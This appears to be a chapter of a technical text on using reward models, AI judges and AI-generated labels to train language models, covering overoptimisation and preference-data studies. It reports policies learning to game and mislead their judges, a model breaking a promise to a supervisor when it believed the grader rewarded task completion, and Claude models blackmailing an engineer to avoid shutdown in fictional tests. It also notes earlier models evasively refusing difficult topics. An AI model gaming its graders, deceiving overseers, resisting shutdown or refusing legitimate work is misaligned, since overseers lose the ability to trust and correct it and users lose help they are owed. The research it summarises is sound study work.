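In the last experiment, a judge trained on 1,500 expert scores labelled one fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new answers, and each one needs a score. Experts couldn't score them all fast enough, so developers use a surrogate environment, which is a reward model, AI judge or simulated user that the policy can query without limit. They use the expensive labels to build it, and each query then costs very little. In one study described below, a judge trained on about 164,000 labelled answers scored more than a million new ones in the longest runs.

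The idea is older than language models. In 2002, Peshkin and Shelton, in *Learning from Scarce Experience*, described what they called a proxy environment. Trying out a policy in the real environment was costly, so they ran a small number of trials, stored the results and used them to estimate the value of any other policy. If trial i followed a sequence of events $h_i$ under an old policy π' and earned $R_i$, the estimate for a new policy π is

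$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,\frac{P(h_i \mid \pi)}{P(h_i \mid \pi')}$$

A trial counts three times as much if the new policy is three times as likely to produce it as the policy that collected it. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, so we can calculate it without a model of the environment.

One of their examples shows how such a proxy fails. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 10 in 99% of trials and -990 in the rest, so its average reward is zero. After 50 trials of the second action, there is a 60% chance that the loss hasn't yet occurred. If it hasn't, the proxy assigns the action a value of 10, and a learner that relies on the proxy will always choose it.

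Language models can also simulate people. AlpacaFarm, a research benchmark from 2023, uses prompted language models in place of human annotators so that researchers can test training methods cheaply. A simulated user is a language model that plays the other side of a whole conversation, such as a customer asking for a refund. This adds another source of error, because the simulated customer may differ from a real one in how it behaves as well as in how it judges. For example, if the simulated customer never loses patience, training doesn't reward the policy for being brief.

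### How training finds the stand-in's mistakes

A judge's accuracy on a fixed dataset is a good guide to its accuracy on similar data, but training a policy against the judge changes the data. Suppose a reward model scores answers correctly, except that it adds 10 points to the one answer in 1,000 that contains a certain flattering phrase. An expert who checked 300 random answers would probably not see the phrase.

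If the developer has the policy write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, an answer with the flattering phrase wins about 1% of the time with ten candidates, 63% with 1,000, and more than 99% with 5,000. Reinforcement learning has the same effect. If the other answers have similar scores and β = 1, the best policy under the formula given earlier uses the phrase in about 96% of its answers. The reward model is then wrong about nearly everything the new policy writes, even though it is still right about 99.9% of the original policy's answers.

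Researchers call it overoptimisation when further training raises the proxy's score but lowers the quality the proxy is supposed to measure. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### The founding experiment

Measuring overoptimisation properly would take human labels at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labeller with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, which they called "gold" scores, as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers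 were really improving.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was to choose the best of k candidate answers according to the proxy. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

$$\text{best of } k:\;\; d\,(\alpha - \gamma d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\;\; d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

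Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and γ sets how quickly the proxy's mistakes cancel the gain. Choosing the best of k gives a KL divergence of log k − (k − 1)/k. With illustrative values of α = 1 and γ = 0.3, the true gains are:

| Candidates | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2γ), which corresponds to 43 candidates, and most of it is lost by 60,000 candidates. A better proxy with half the γ would double the peak gain but need about 180,000 candidates to reach it. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

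Proxies of every size trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Above that threshold, more labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Using four times as many labels improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same labels made no difference to it. The researchers found no simple formula linking the number of labels to α and γ.

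They also worked out what random error alone would do. If the proxy's score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions, then each extra point of proxy score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true reward. With equal variances, half the apparent gain is real. More optimisation gives diminishing value for the effort but never lowers the true reward. The fall in the experiments must therefore have another cause, either noise with more extreme values or mistakes that get worse on unfamiliar answers. Gao and colleagues think the second is mainly responsible. A proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, for example, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

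*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern of overoptimisation in DPO and similar methods, even though they drop the reward model. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

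The gold model makes these experiments possible but limits what they can show. Reward models tend to make similar mistakes, so a proxy's scores may match the gold model's more closely than they would match a person's judgments. The set-up also leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what those people want.

### How far a given number of labels allows the policy to move

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for the number of labels. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, K the limit on the KL divergence, and p the chance that a labelled answer is relevant to a new prompt. They model the rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution and prove that no method can gain more than

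$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pn)\}}$$

The part with n comes from counting answers. A set of n comparisons covers at most 2n answers, of which about 2pn are relevant to a given prompt, and the labels provide no information about any others. A policy can at best choose the top one of these relevant answers, and the highest of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The limit on drift works similarly, since a KL divergence of K roughly lets a policy choose the best of $e^K$ answers.

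Because of the logarithm, additional labels quickly help less. Going from 1,000 labels to a million raises √(log n) by only 41%. The useful amount of drift grows just as slowly, so a developer with ten times as many labels can justify raising K by about 2.3. Developers rarely know p, so the formula is more helpful for adjusting a limit that already works than for choosing the first one.

In the theory, the true reward levels off instead of falling, because the theoretical reward model scores each answer at its expected true reward given the labels. An answer unlike any in the labeled data therefore gets an average score. A real reward model can mistakenly give such an answer a very high score.

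Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log n) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 72 to 80% for one based on √n. A curve based on log n did almost as well as the first, so the exact shape is uncertain. Every training prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The results may therefore reflect the number of prompts as much as the number of labels. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

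### Current AI judges

Many developers now replace a single score with a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three leading models then graded the same answers. The panel agreed with human graders about as well as people typically agree with each other, though its grades were not ground truth.

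Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. The researchers then looked at criteria for which this judge had just started giving the policy credit. Early in training, all three panel models rejected 39% of these new credits, and by the end they rejected 65%. On the scientific questions, the rejection rate rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects, with no upward trend.

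The harm from training with the weak judge also showed up on a separate health test, where that policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

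A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. Strong judges preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model when they used the rubric's criteria, but they preferred the original when they compared the answers without the criteria. Most of the gains were on criteria that reward an answer for including something, while accuracy, relevance and brevity declined. A perfect judge of the same criteria would have rewarded the same changes.

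Policies can learn to exploit even judges that reason before they give a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models on its scores to act as stand-in judges. Policies trained with stand-ins that did not reason showed the familiar rise and fall in gold score. Policies trained with reasoning stand-ins reached very high gold scores, but their answers showed that they had learned to write text that misled judges, including the gold judge, instead of doing the task. The same approach misled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where a policy with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time at creative writing.

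After training, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge at similar rates on a fixed test set, so the test was of little use in predicting how differently they would perform when used to train policies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews another study in which reward models that reason did better on validation data, but lost much of their advantage, and often fell behind, once policies were trained against them. Liu and colleagues' result also weakens the case for gold-judge experiments in general, because a policy can learn to fool the gold judge without training against it. Gao and colleagues had warned that their formulas might fail once models could actively manipulate a proxy.

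### Asking an expert a few well-chosen questions

Another line of theory concerns how few questions a learner needs to ask an expert if it can practise as much as it likes. In *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets*, Amortila, Jiang and colleagues (2022) consider a task with H steps and a choice of action at each. The learner can go back to the state it has just left and try again, and it can ask the expert what to do in any state it reaches. They assume that the total reward the expert would earn from a state is a weighted sum of d known features of that state. Even with this assumption, the number of trials needed to learn without an expert can grow exponentially with d or H. With an expert, about d questions are enough regardless of H, and the number of trials no longer grows exponentially.

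Their algorithm, DELPHI, chooses the most optimistic guess for the d weights that fits the expert's answers so far. If the guess is right, every state has at least one action for which the immediate reward plus the predicted value of the next state equals the predicted value of the current one. The learner keeps taking such actions. If it reaches a state where no action passes this test, the guess must be wrong, and it asks the expert. The answer gives a linear equation for the weights that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. With d unknown weights, there can be at most d + 1 such equations, so 50 features require at most 51 questions, though estimating the averages from samples adds a logarithmic factor. If the learner completes many runs without a failed test, its predictions are accurate, and because they were optimistic, its policy is about as good as the expert's.

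The number of practice trials is still enormous. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it grows as d²H⁵A/ε⁴, where A is the number of actions and ε the acceptable loss. With 50 features, ten steps, two actions and ε = 0.1, that is 5 trillion trials. A language model can easily return to an earlier point in a text, but the theory also requires trials that show the true reward, which a surrogate environment can't guarantee.

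An expert may also be of little help if the learner cannot imitate it. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studies an expert who reports how good each action is. If the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's, the number of questions grows only with H²A/ε² and the logarithm of the number of policies. If it does not, some tasks require questions or trials in proportion to the number of policies. That number can be nearly as large as 2^H, which could mean hundreds of millions of questions or trials for a task with H = 30 steps.

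In Li's example, the learner can succeed by finding one secret sequence of moves. Any other sequence leads to one of about 2^H final questions, which the learner would have to know how to answer. The expert knows all the answers, so it rates nearly every early move as equally good. Its advice therefore doesn't help the learner find the secret sequence, even though a policy in the learner's own set would do as well as the expert. A human expert could mislead a model in the same way by approving a first step that only the expert knows how to follow up.

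### New labels, ensembles and limits on drift

The most direct remedy for overoptimisation is to buy new expensive labels on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If m rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, the gain from reinforcement learning becomes

$$d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d + \gamma \log m)$$

Because of the last term, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, about 0.69γd. If every round needs the same number of labels, each further improvement of that size takes twice as many labels as the one before. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as reliable near the new policy as the first one was near the original. The calculation must also fail at some point, since the formula doesn't hold for very short distances.

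*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining on AlpacaFarm. Overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds, but the improvements also got smaller. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

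Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why new answers make labels more valuable. Their theory depends on coverage, a number C that is large when the answers of the ideal policy are rare under the policy that writes the training data. Leaving out constants, learning the ideal policy to within an error ε takes about

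$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ labels from a fixed dataset, or } C\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \text{ with new answers each round}$$

With C = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 million labels compared with 46,000. The first round of labels moves the policy closer to the ideal one, so its next answers are more relevant and it learns more from labels on them. The logarithmic formula can't hold for arbitrarily small errors, because noisy comparisons require at least about 1/ε² labels, however well chosen the answers are.

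The first batch must still contain about C labels. Kim and colleagues also describe a way to choose answers in advance that removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds, which would suit human labellers better than frequent small batches. Their proofs use a simple class of policies and assume that the labels follow the true preferences. If an AI judge labels every round, the policy will quickly converge on the judge's preferences instead.

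Other remedies need few or no new expert labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model access to the policy's internal representations, which change during training and differ when the policy is exploiting the reward model. This may help the reward model stay accurate as the policy changes, but the representations contain no new information about what experts prefer.

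Developers can also train several reward models on the same labels and trust a high score only if the models agree. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that such ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it. An ensemble catches mistakes that differ between its members, but not a bias that they all learn from the labels.

Limiting the KL divergence requires no extra labels, but it doesn't improve the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. There is also no KL limit that is safe in every setting. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than choosing the best of k for the same improvement. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies a model for legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15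 and 45 of training while the proxy reward rose, although the KL divergence was still only 0.007. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers were longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

Developers therefore need a way to tell when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. The stronger judge may also be biased, but a constant bias can't explain why its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise. The policies that fooled Liu and colleagues' gold judge would pass this check, so some checks should use experts. At ProMedical's price, each expert check accurate to within 5 points would cost about $1,500.

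Mahmoud and colleagues found a measure that requires no outside judge. They show the policy the criteria, have it write answers, and calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without seeing the criteria. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score was still rising at or near the end of the run. But because the measure depends on the criteria, it can't detect problems that the criteria leave out.

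### When the model learns to please the grader

A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes without representing the reward model, simply because certain phrases earned higher scores. A more capable model might learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

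The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded a compact way of writing loops in Python, while OpenAI's leadership wanted ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy wrote compact loops than the second did. A positive gap means the model sided with the grader.

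They measured this gap at several stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 to improve its capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap tended to grow during training. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. To check the method, they also tested gpt-oss-120b before and after training that taught it to cheat on coding tasks. Its average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

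The same method showed that the model's honesty depended on the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
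|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both sets of documents made the early model break fewer promises, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than either figure alone, and it grew from 16 points to 78. Safety training might have changed these results, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves.

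Reward-seeking limits what more expensive labels can achieve. If experts replaced the AI judge, a reward-seeking model could learn to predict the experts' labels and would then earn the same reward as a model that had the aims its developers intended. Højmark and colleagues note that training on a wider range of situations may fail for the same reason. Expert checks on the finished model could also miss the problem if the model behaves well because it predicts that it is being graded.

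## What do alignment pipelines that use AI feedback show?

The most direct way to compare human and AI labels is to collect both for the same preference pairs, train a model on each set, and ask people which model they prefer. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) did this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversation and giving harmless ones. They used public datasets that people had already labelled, with about 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs for each kind of conversation. PaLM 2 Large, one of Google's strongest models at the time, labelled the same pairs. The reward models and policies all started from the smallest PaLM 2 model.

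For each pair, the AI judge gave a probability that each answer was better. For summaries and helpfulness it wrote out its reasoning first, while for harmlessness its prompt contained two worked examples. It judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the researchers averaged the two results to reduce the effect of its bias toward one position. Three human raters then compared the trained models on each of about 2,000 test items.

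Training on AI labels worked about as well as training on human labels for summarization and helpfulness. Raters preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time with AI labels and 73% with human labels. For helpful answers, the figures were 63% and 64%. When raters compared the two trained models directly, neither had a significant advantage. For harmlessness, training on AI labels worked better. Raters judged 88% of the resulting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

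Both trained models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and people tend to prefer longer ones. Lee and colleagues estimated how often raters would have preferred the trained models' summaries if the lengths had been equal, and the rates fell from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%. Length therefore accounted for more than half of each trained model's apparent advantage over the starting model.

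The reward models trained on AI labels were also less accurate. On held-out human comparisons of summaries, they picked the preferred summary 74% of the time, compared with 79% for those trained on human labels. The gap was wider for helpfulness, at 68% compared with 76%. Part of the gap may not matter for the policy, because a reward model trained on human labels can also learn the habits of its particular labellers. In another test, Lee and colleagues gave the AI judge either a basic prompt or a detailed one that asked for reasoning. The basic prompt led to a more accurate reward model (78% compared with 74%), but raters preferred the policy trained using the detailed prompt in 59% of comparisons.

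Labels from a much weaker judge worked almost as well. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 63% of summary pairs, compared with 78% for the large one, and when the order of the summaries was reversed, it chose the same position 56% of the time. If its mistakes were random, the (1 − 2q)² rule would give each of its labels about a fifth of the information in one from the large judge. Yet the policy trained with its labels beat the starting model 68% of the time, and the difference from the large judge's 71% could be chance. With 92,000 pairs, the amount of information in the labels probably no longer limited the policy. The experiment shows that AI labels can replace human ones when there are plenty of both, but not how many AI labels it takes to replace one human label.

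Adding AI labels to the human ones did not help either. The policy trained on both sets beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, and this difference could again be chance. Lee and colleagues suggest training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the resulting policy's answers, but they did not test this. They estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents in 2023 and a human label 67 cents.

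### Feedback, or a better teacher?

A strong model can both judge answers and write them. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested which use was better. Many open models of the time were first trained to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from GPT-4. If such a model improved in the second step, the cause might have been the feedback itself, or simply that GPT-4 was a stronger teacher than GPT-3.5.

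The experiments used about 46,000 prompts from conversations that people had shared online. In the standard pipeline, a model first learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. GPT-4 or Claude then judged one pair of answers to each of the remaining 41,000 or so prompts, and the model trained on those judgments with DPO. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model was usually more than 10 percentage points higher than that of a model that only imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.

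They then skipped the feedback and trained models to imitate GPT-4's or Claude's answers to all the prompts. For every base model they tested, this did at least as well as the full pipeline. When the stronger model also wrote the answers for the first step, the feedback step added little or nothing.

A small simulation with 100 possible answers ranked by quality suggests why. The teacher's typical answer ranks around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Comparing the student's answers with one another identifies the best of them, but few or none are as good as the teacher's usual answer. Imitating the teacher brings the student to that level directly. Feedback could still make a student better than its teacher if the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher did. That possibility matters most to a laboratory with no stronger model to imitate.

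Comparisons are cheaper than written answers to collect from people, but not always from a language model. The model has to read the prompt and both answers before it can compare them, and Sharma and colleagues point out that this can cost more than writing one answer.

GPT-4 supplied the preferences and scored the final models, using the same prompt for both. This should have helped the models trained on its preferences, so the finding that they did not win is more convincing. But GPT-4 may also give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, which would help the models that imitated it. No human raters checked which effect was larger.

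### A few human labels behind many AI ones

The AI labels in these comparisons came from large general-purpose models. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a model with only 125 million parameters. They split 100,000 human-labelled pairs of chatbot answers in half, trained the small model on one half and had it label the other. They then trained larger models on that other half, using either the small model's labels or the original human ones.

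A separate reward model served as the gold judge. It gave a student with 1.3 billion parameters a score of 4.84 when trained on the small model's labels and 4.63 when trained on the human labels. A student with 13 billion parameters scored 6.91 and 6.69, respectively. The smaller student scored 4.52 with labels from GPT-4, which had not been trained on the human comparisons.

The small labeller was cheap to run, but it had learned from 50,000 human labels. With 6,250 human labels, its student scored 4.31, close to the 4.37 of a student trained on human labels for all the remaining pairs. However, this test was not sensitive enough to measure the benefit of extra labels, since the student trained on about 94,000 human labels scored lower than the one trained on 50,000. The close scores therefore don't establish a saving of more than 90% in human labels.

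Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. The small model's labels agreed with the human ones on only 61% of pairs. Tao and Li trained a student on just the remaining pairs, using the small model's labels, so every label contradicted the human one. Its score still rose by 1.79 points over the untrained model, compared with 2.61 points when they used all the small model's labels. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to write like an assistant, which both answers in a pair can teach. Some of the human labels may also have been wrong, since the gold judge agreed with the small model on 44% of the disputed pairs. As a second check, Tao and Li had GPT-4 compare answers to 100 prompts, and the two kinds of label performed about equally well, but no people rated the results.

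Galatolo and Beloucif started with far fewer human labels in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (August 2026). They fed a language model both answers from each of 500 labelled pairs and recorded the activations in its middle layers, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on these activations to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. The probe labelled up to 50,000 more pairs. In their implementation this step added about 70% to preference training time, though they outline a way to avoid nearly all of that.

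On the dataset of human preferences that Tao and Li had used, the probe agreed with the labels on only 58 to 62% of pairs, but people agree with each other on only about 63%. The main test used DPO to train five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Training on the probe's 50,000 labels gave better results than training on the 500 original labels in four of the five models. The probe's labels also gave better results than 1,000 original labels in four models, but worse results than 2,500 in all five. In most cases, using the probe to extend 500 labels was therefore about as effective as training on 1,000 to 2,500 original labels.

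With another training method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), models trained on the probe's labels often beat models trained on all 50,000 original labels. Better labels can't easily explain this. On two other datasets, also with IPO, models trained on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels in all ten comparisons. IPO may have harmed the models more when the labels were consistent, which would make noisy labels look better than they were.

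An AI judge scored nearly all these tests. As a check, four people compared 250 pairs of answers, and they generally favored the same models as the judge. They preferred one IPO model trained on the probe's labels to the model trained on 50,000 original labels, with 76% wins, 5% ties and 19% losses. Those percentages fit 16 wins, one tie and four losses, so the result may rest on as few as 21 comparisons. For DPO, people preferred the model trained on 50,000 original labels by about three to one.

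### Constitutional AI

Using AI labels in alignment goes back to Anthropic's work in 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with labels from an AI guided by about ten written principles, which they called a constitution.

Training had two stages. The first started with a model that had already been trained on people's comparisons to be helpful, but not to be harmless. The researchers gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. They then asked it to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and rewrite it. After several rounds with different principles, they trained a language model to imitate the final versions.

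In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI model chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers trained one reward model on about 183,000 of these AI comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. The human labels therefore taught the model what a helpful answer was, while people influenced harmlessness through the principles, a few worked examples and the prompts that crowd workers had written to provoke the model.

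Crowd workers then compared the finished models in conversation. At the same level of helpfulness, they found the new model less harmful than earlier ones, including those trained on human labels for harmlessness. But the earlier labellers had followed different instructions. They had rewarded evasive answers, and models trained on their labels often refused to discuss difficult topics. For the new evaluation, Anthropic told the crowd workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Training on new human labels collected under those instructions might have worked as well as using AI feedback.

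The comparison does show that AI labels can be updated with little work when developers change what they want from a model. Anthropic had decided it no longer wanted evasive answers. With human labels, it would have had to give the labellers new instructions and collect tens of thousands of new comparisons, but with AI labels it could rewrite the principles and run the judge again. Bai and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for developing the method. They also warned that automating such decisions could make them harder to see.

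### Open recipes

Leading laboratories rarely publish their preference data, so most of the detailed evidence comes from open projects. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, is a full recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. The institute took prompts, many of them supplied by people, and collected answers from a range of models, including Tülu itself. GPT-4o then provided the preferences by scoring the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model has about 270,000 preference pairs.

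In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared Tülu's preference data with four other open datasets. They trained the same two models on each dataset, using DPO with identical settings, then ran 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction-following on the trained models. These tests check answers automatically, so no AI judge's preferences affected the scores.

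Tülu's data gave the highest average score for both models, raising a Llama model from 50.1 to 54.0 and a Qwen model from 56.6 to 59.6. UltraFeedback, an older dataset scored by GPT-4, raised the Llama model to 51.4, while HelpSteer, scored by people, raised it only to 50.4. HelpSteer is also much smaller, and more than a third of its prompts are of average or poor quality, so this comparison doesn't show that human labels are worse.

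Tülu's gains were also uneven. The Llama model's score rose from 12% to 23% on competition maths problems and from 72% to 80% on following instructions, but by only about 1 point on general knowledge. The tests provide little evidence of whether the model had become safer or more honest in conversation.

In every dataset except one devoted to code, a separate reward model agreed with the dataset's choice of the better answer in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements probably involve answers of nearly equal quality, and the reward model also makes mistakes. Djuhera and colleagues still used its scores, along with ratings of prompt quality, to select pairs from all five datasets. The resulting set was 30% smaller than Tülu's and gave better results on the main tests.

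Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models from 2025, used AI labels on a much larger scale. Human annotators verified a comparatively small set of preferences, which guided language models in checking and relabelling 40 million pairs. The developers trained the reward models on 26 million of these pairs, and the models scored highest on seven reward-model tests. A few human labels can thus influence millions of AI labels, as in the methods for spending a labelling budget, but a mistake in the verified set can affect just as many. The tests measured only accuracy on fixed pairs, not whether the reward models remain reliable when a policy trains against them.

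### Learning from two weak answers

Tülu's pairs include answers from strong models, so its gains could come partly from imitation, as in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. In 2025, Geng and colleagues ruled this out by using answers that were worse than those the student could already write. They paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter student on these pairs with DPO. The student matched Tülu 3, which had relied on GPT-4o, across 11 tests of skills such as maths and general knowledge.

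They call the explanation the delta learning hypothesis: a pair can teach a model through the difference in quality between its answers, even if both are poor. At the start of DPO training, each pair moves the policy in the direction

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\big[\log \pi(a_w|x) - \log \pi(a_l|x)\big]$$

In preference training, whatever the two answers have in common largely cancels. Suppose the two small models score 3 and 5 out of 10 for accuracy, and the student scores 7. Imitating the better small model would pull the student down towards 5. Training on the pairs teaches it only that the more accurate answer is better, which can push it above 7. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, imitating weak answers could make a model worse even when preference training on the same answers improved it. They also proved, for a simple classifier, that the gap between two weak teachers can improve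 a stronger student.

The labels are almost free because they need no judge, only a rule that the larger model's answer is better, but that rule is often wrong. Suppose the larger model answers 50% of questions correctly and the smaller one 35%, independently of each other. Exactly one model is right on half the questions, and the rule picks the correct answer on 65% of those. If the smaller model were right only 10% of the time, the rule would pick the correct answer on 90% of such questions, and each of those labels would carry about seven times as much information by the (1 − 2q)² rule.

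A wider gap can also bring unwanted differences. If the larger model writes longer answers, the student learns to write longer answers as well as more accurate ones, and adding more pairs won't separate the two effects. The student in the main experiment also had the advantage of earlier training on Tülu's example answers, some of which came from stronger models. The result therefore shows that the preference stage can work without a strong judge, but not that the whole pipeline can work without stronger models.

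The Allen Institute has since used the idea in its own models. OLMo 2 followed Tülu 3's recipe. OLMo 3, released in late 2025, instead paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one.

### Advice, documents and stories

AI-written training data can take forms other than comparisons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such data to fix a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, models working as autonomous agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats. The researchers think that, as a result, the models fell back in unfamiliar situations on what they had learned from pretraining text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI.

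They first tried training on the problem itself. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and an AI judge kept only the responses in which it refused. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 then misbehaved, averaged over three tests that offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

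| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss the ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The plain refusals helped surprisingly little, even though each showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. Responses that explained why the action was wrong worked far better. Choosing responses with the reward model from Anthropic's usual training worked less well than choosing them with the AI judge. The researchers suspect that this reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such scenarios, so labels that work well for ordinary chats may help little elsewhere.

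The advice data was the most efficient and the least like the test. In these conversations a person, not the AI, faces the dilemma, and Claude talks it through with them. Claude wrote the prompts and first answers, then rewrote each answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Without that rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of 1%. People mainly contributed the constitution and the design of the process, and nobody had to label thousands of answers.

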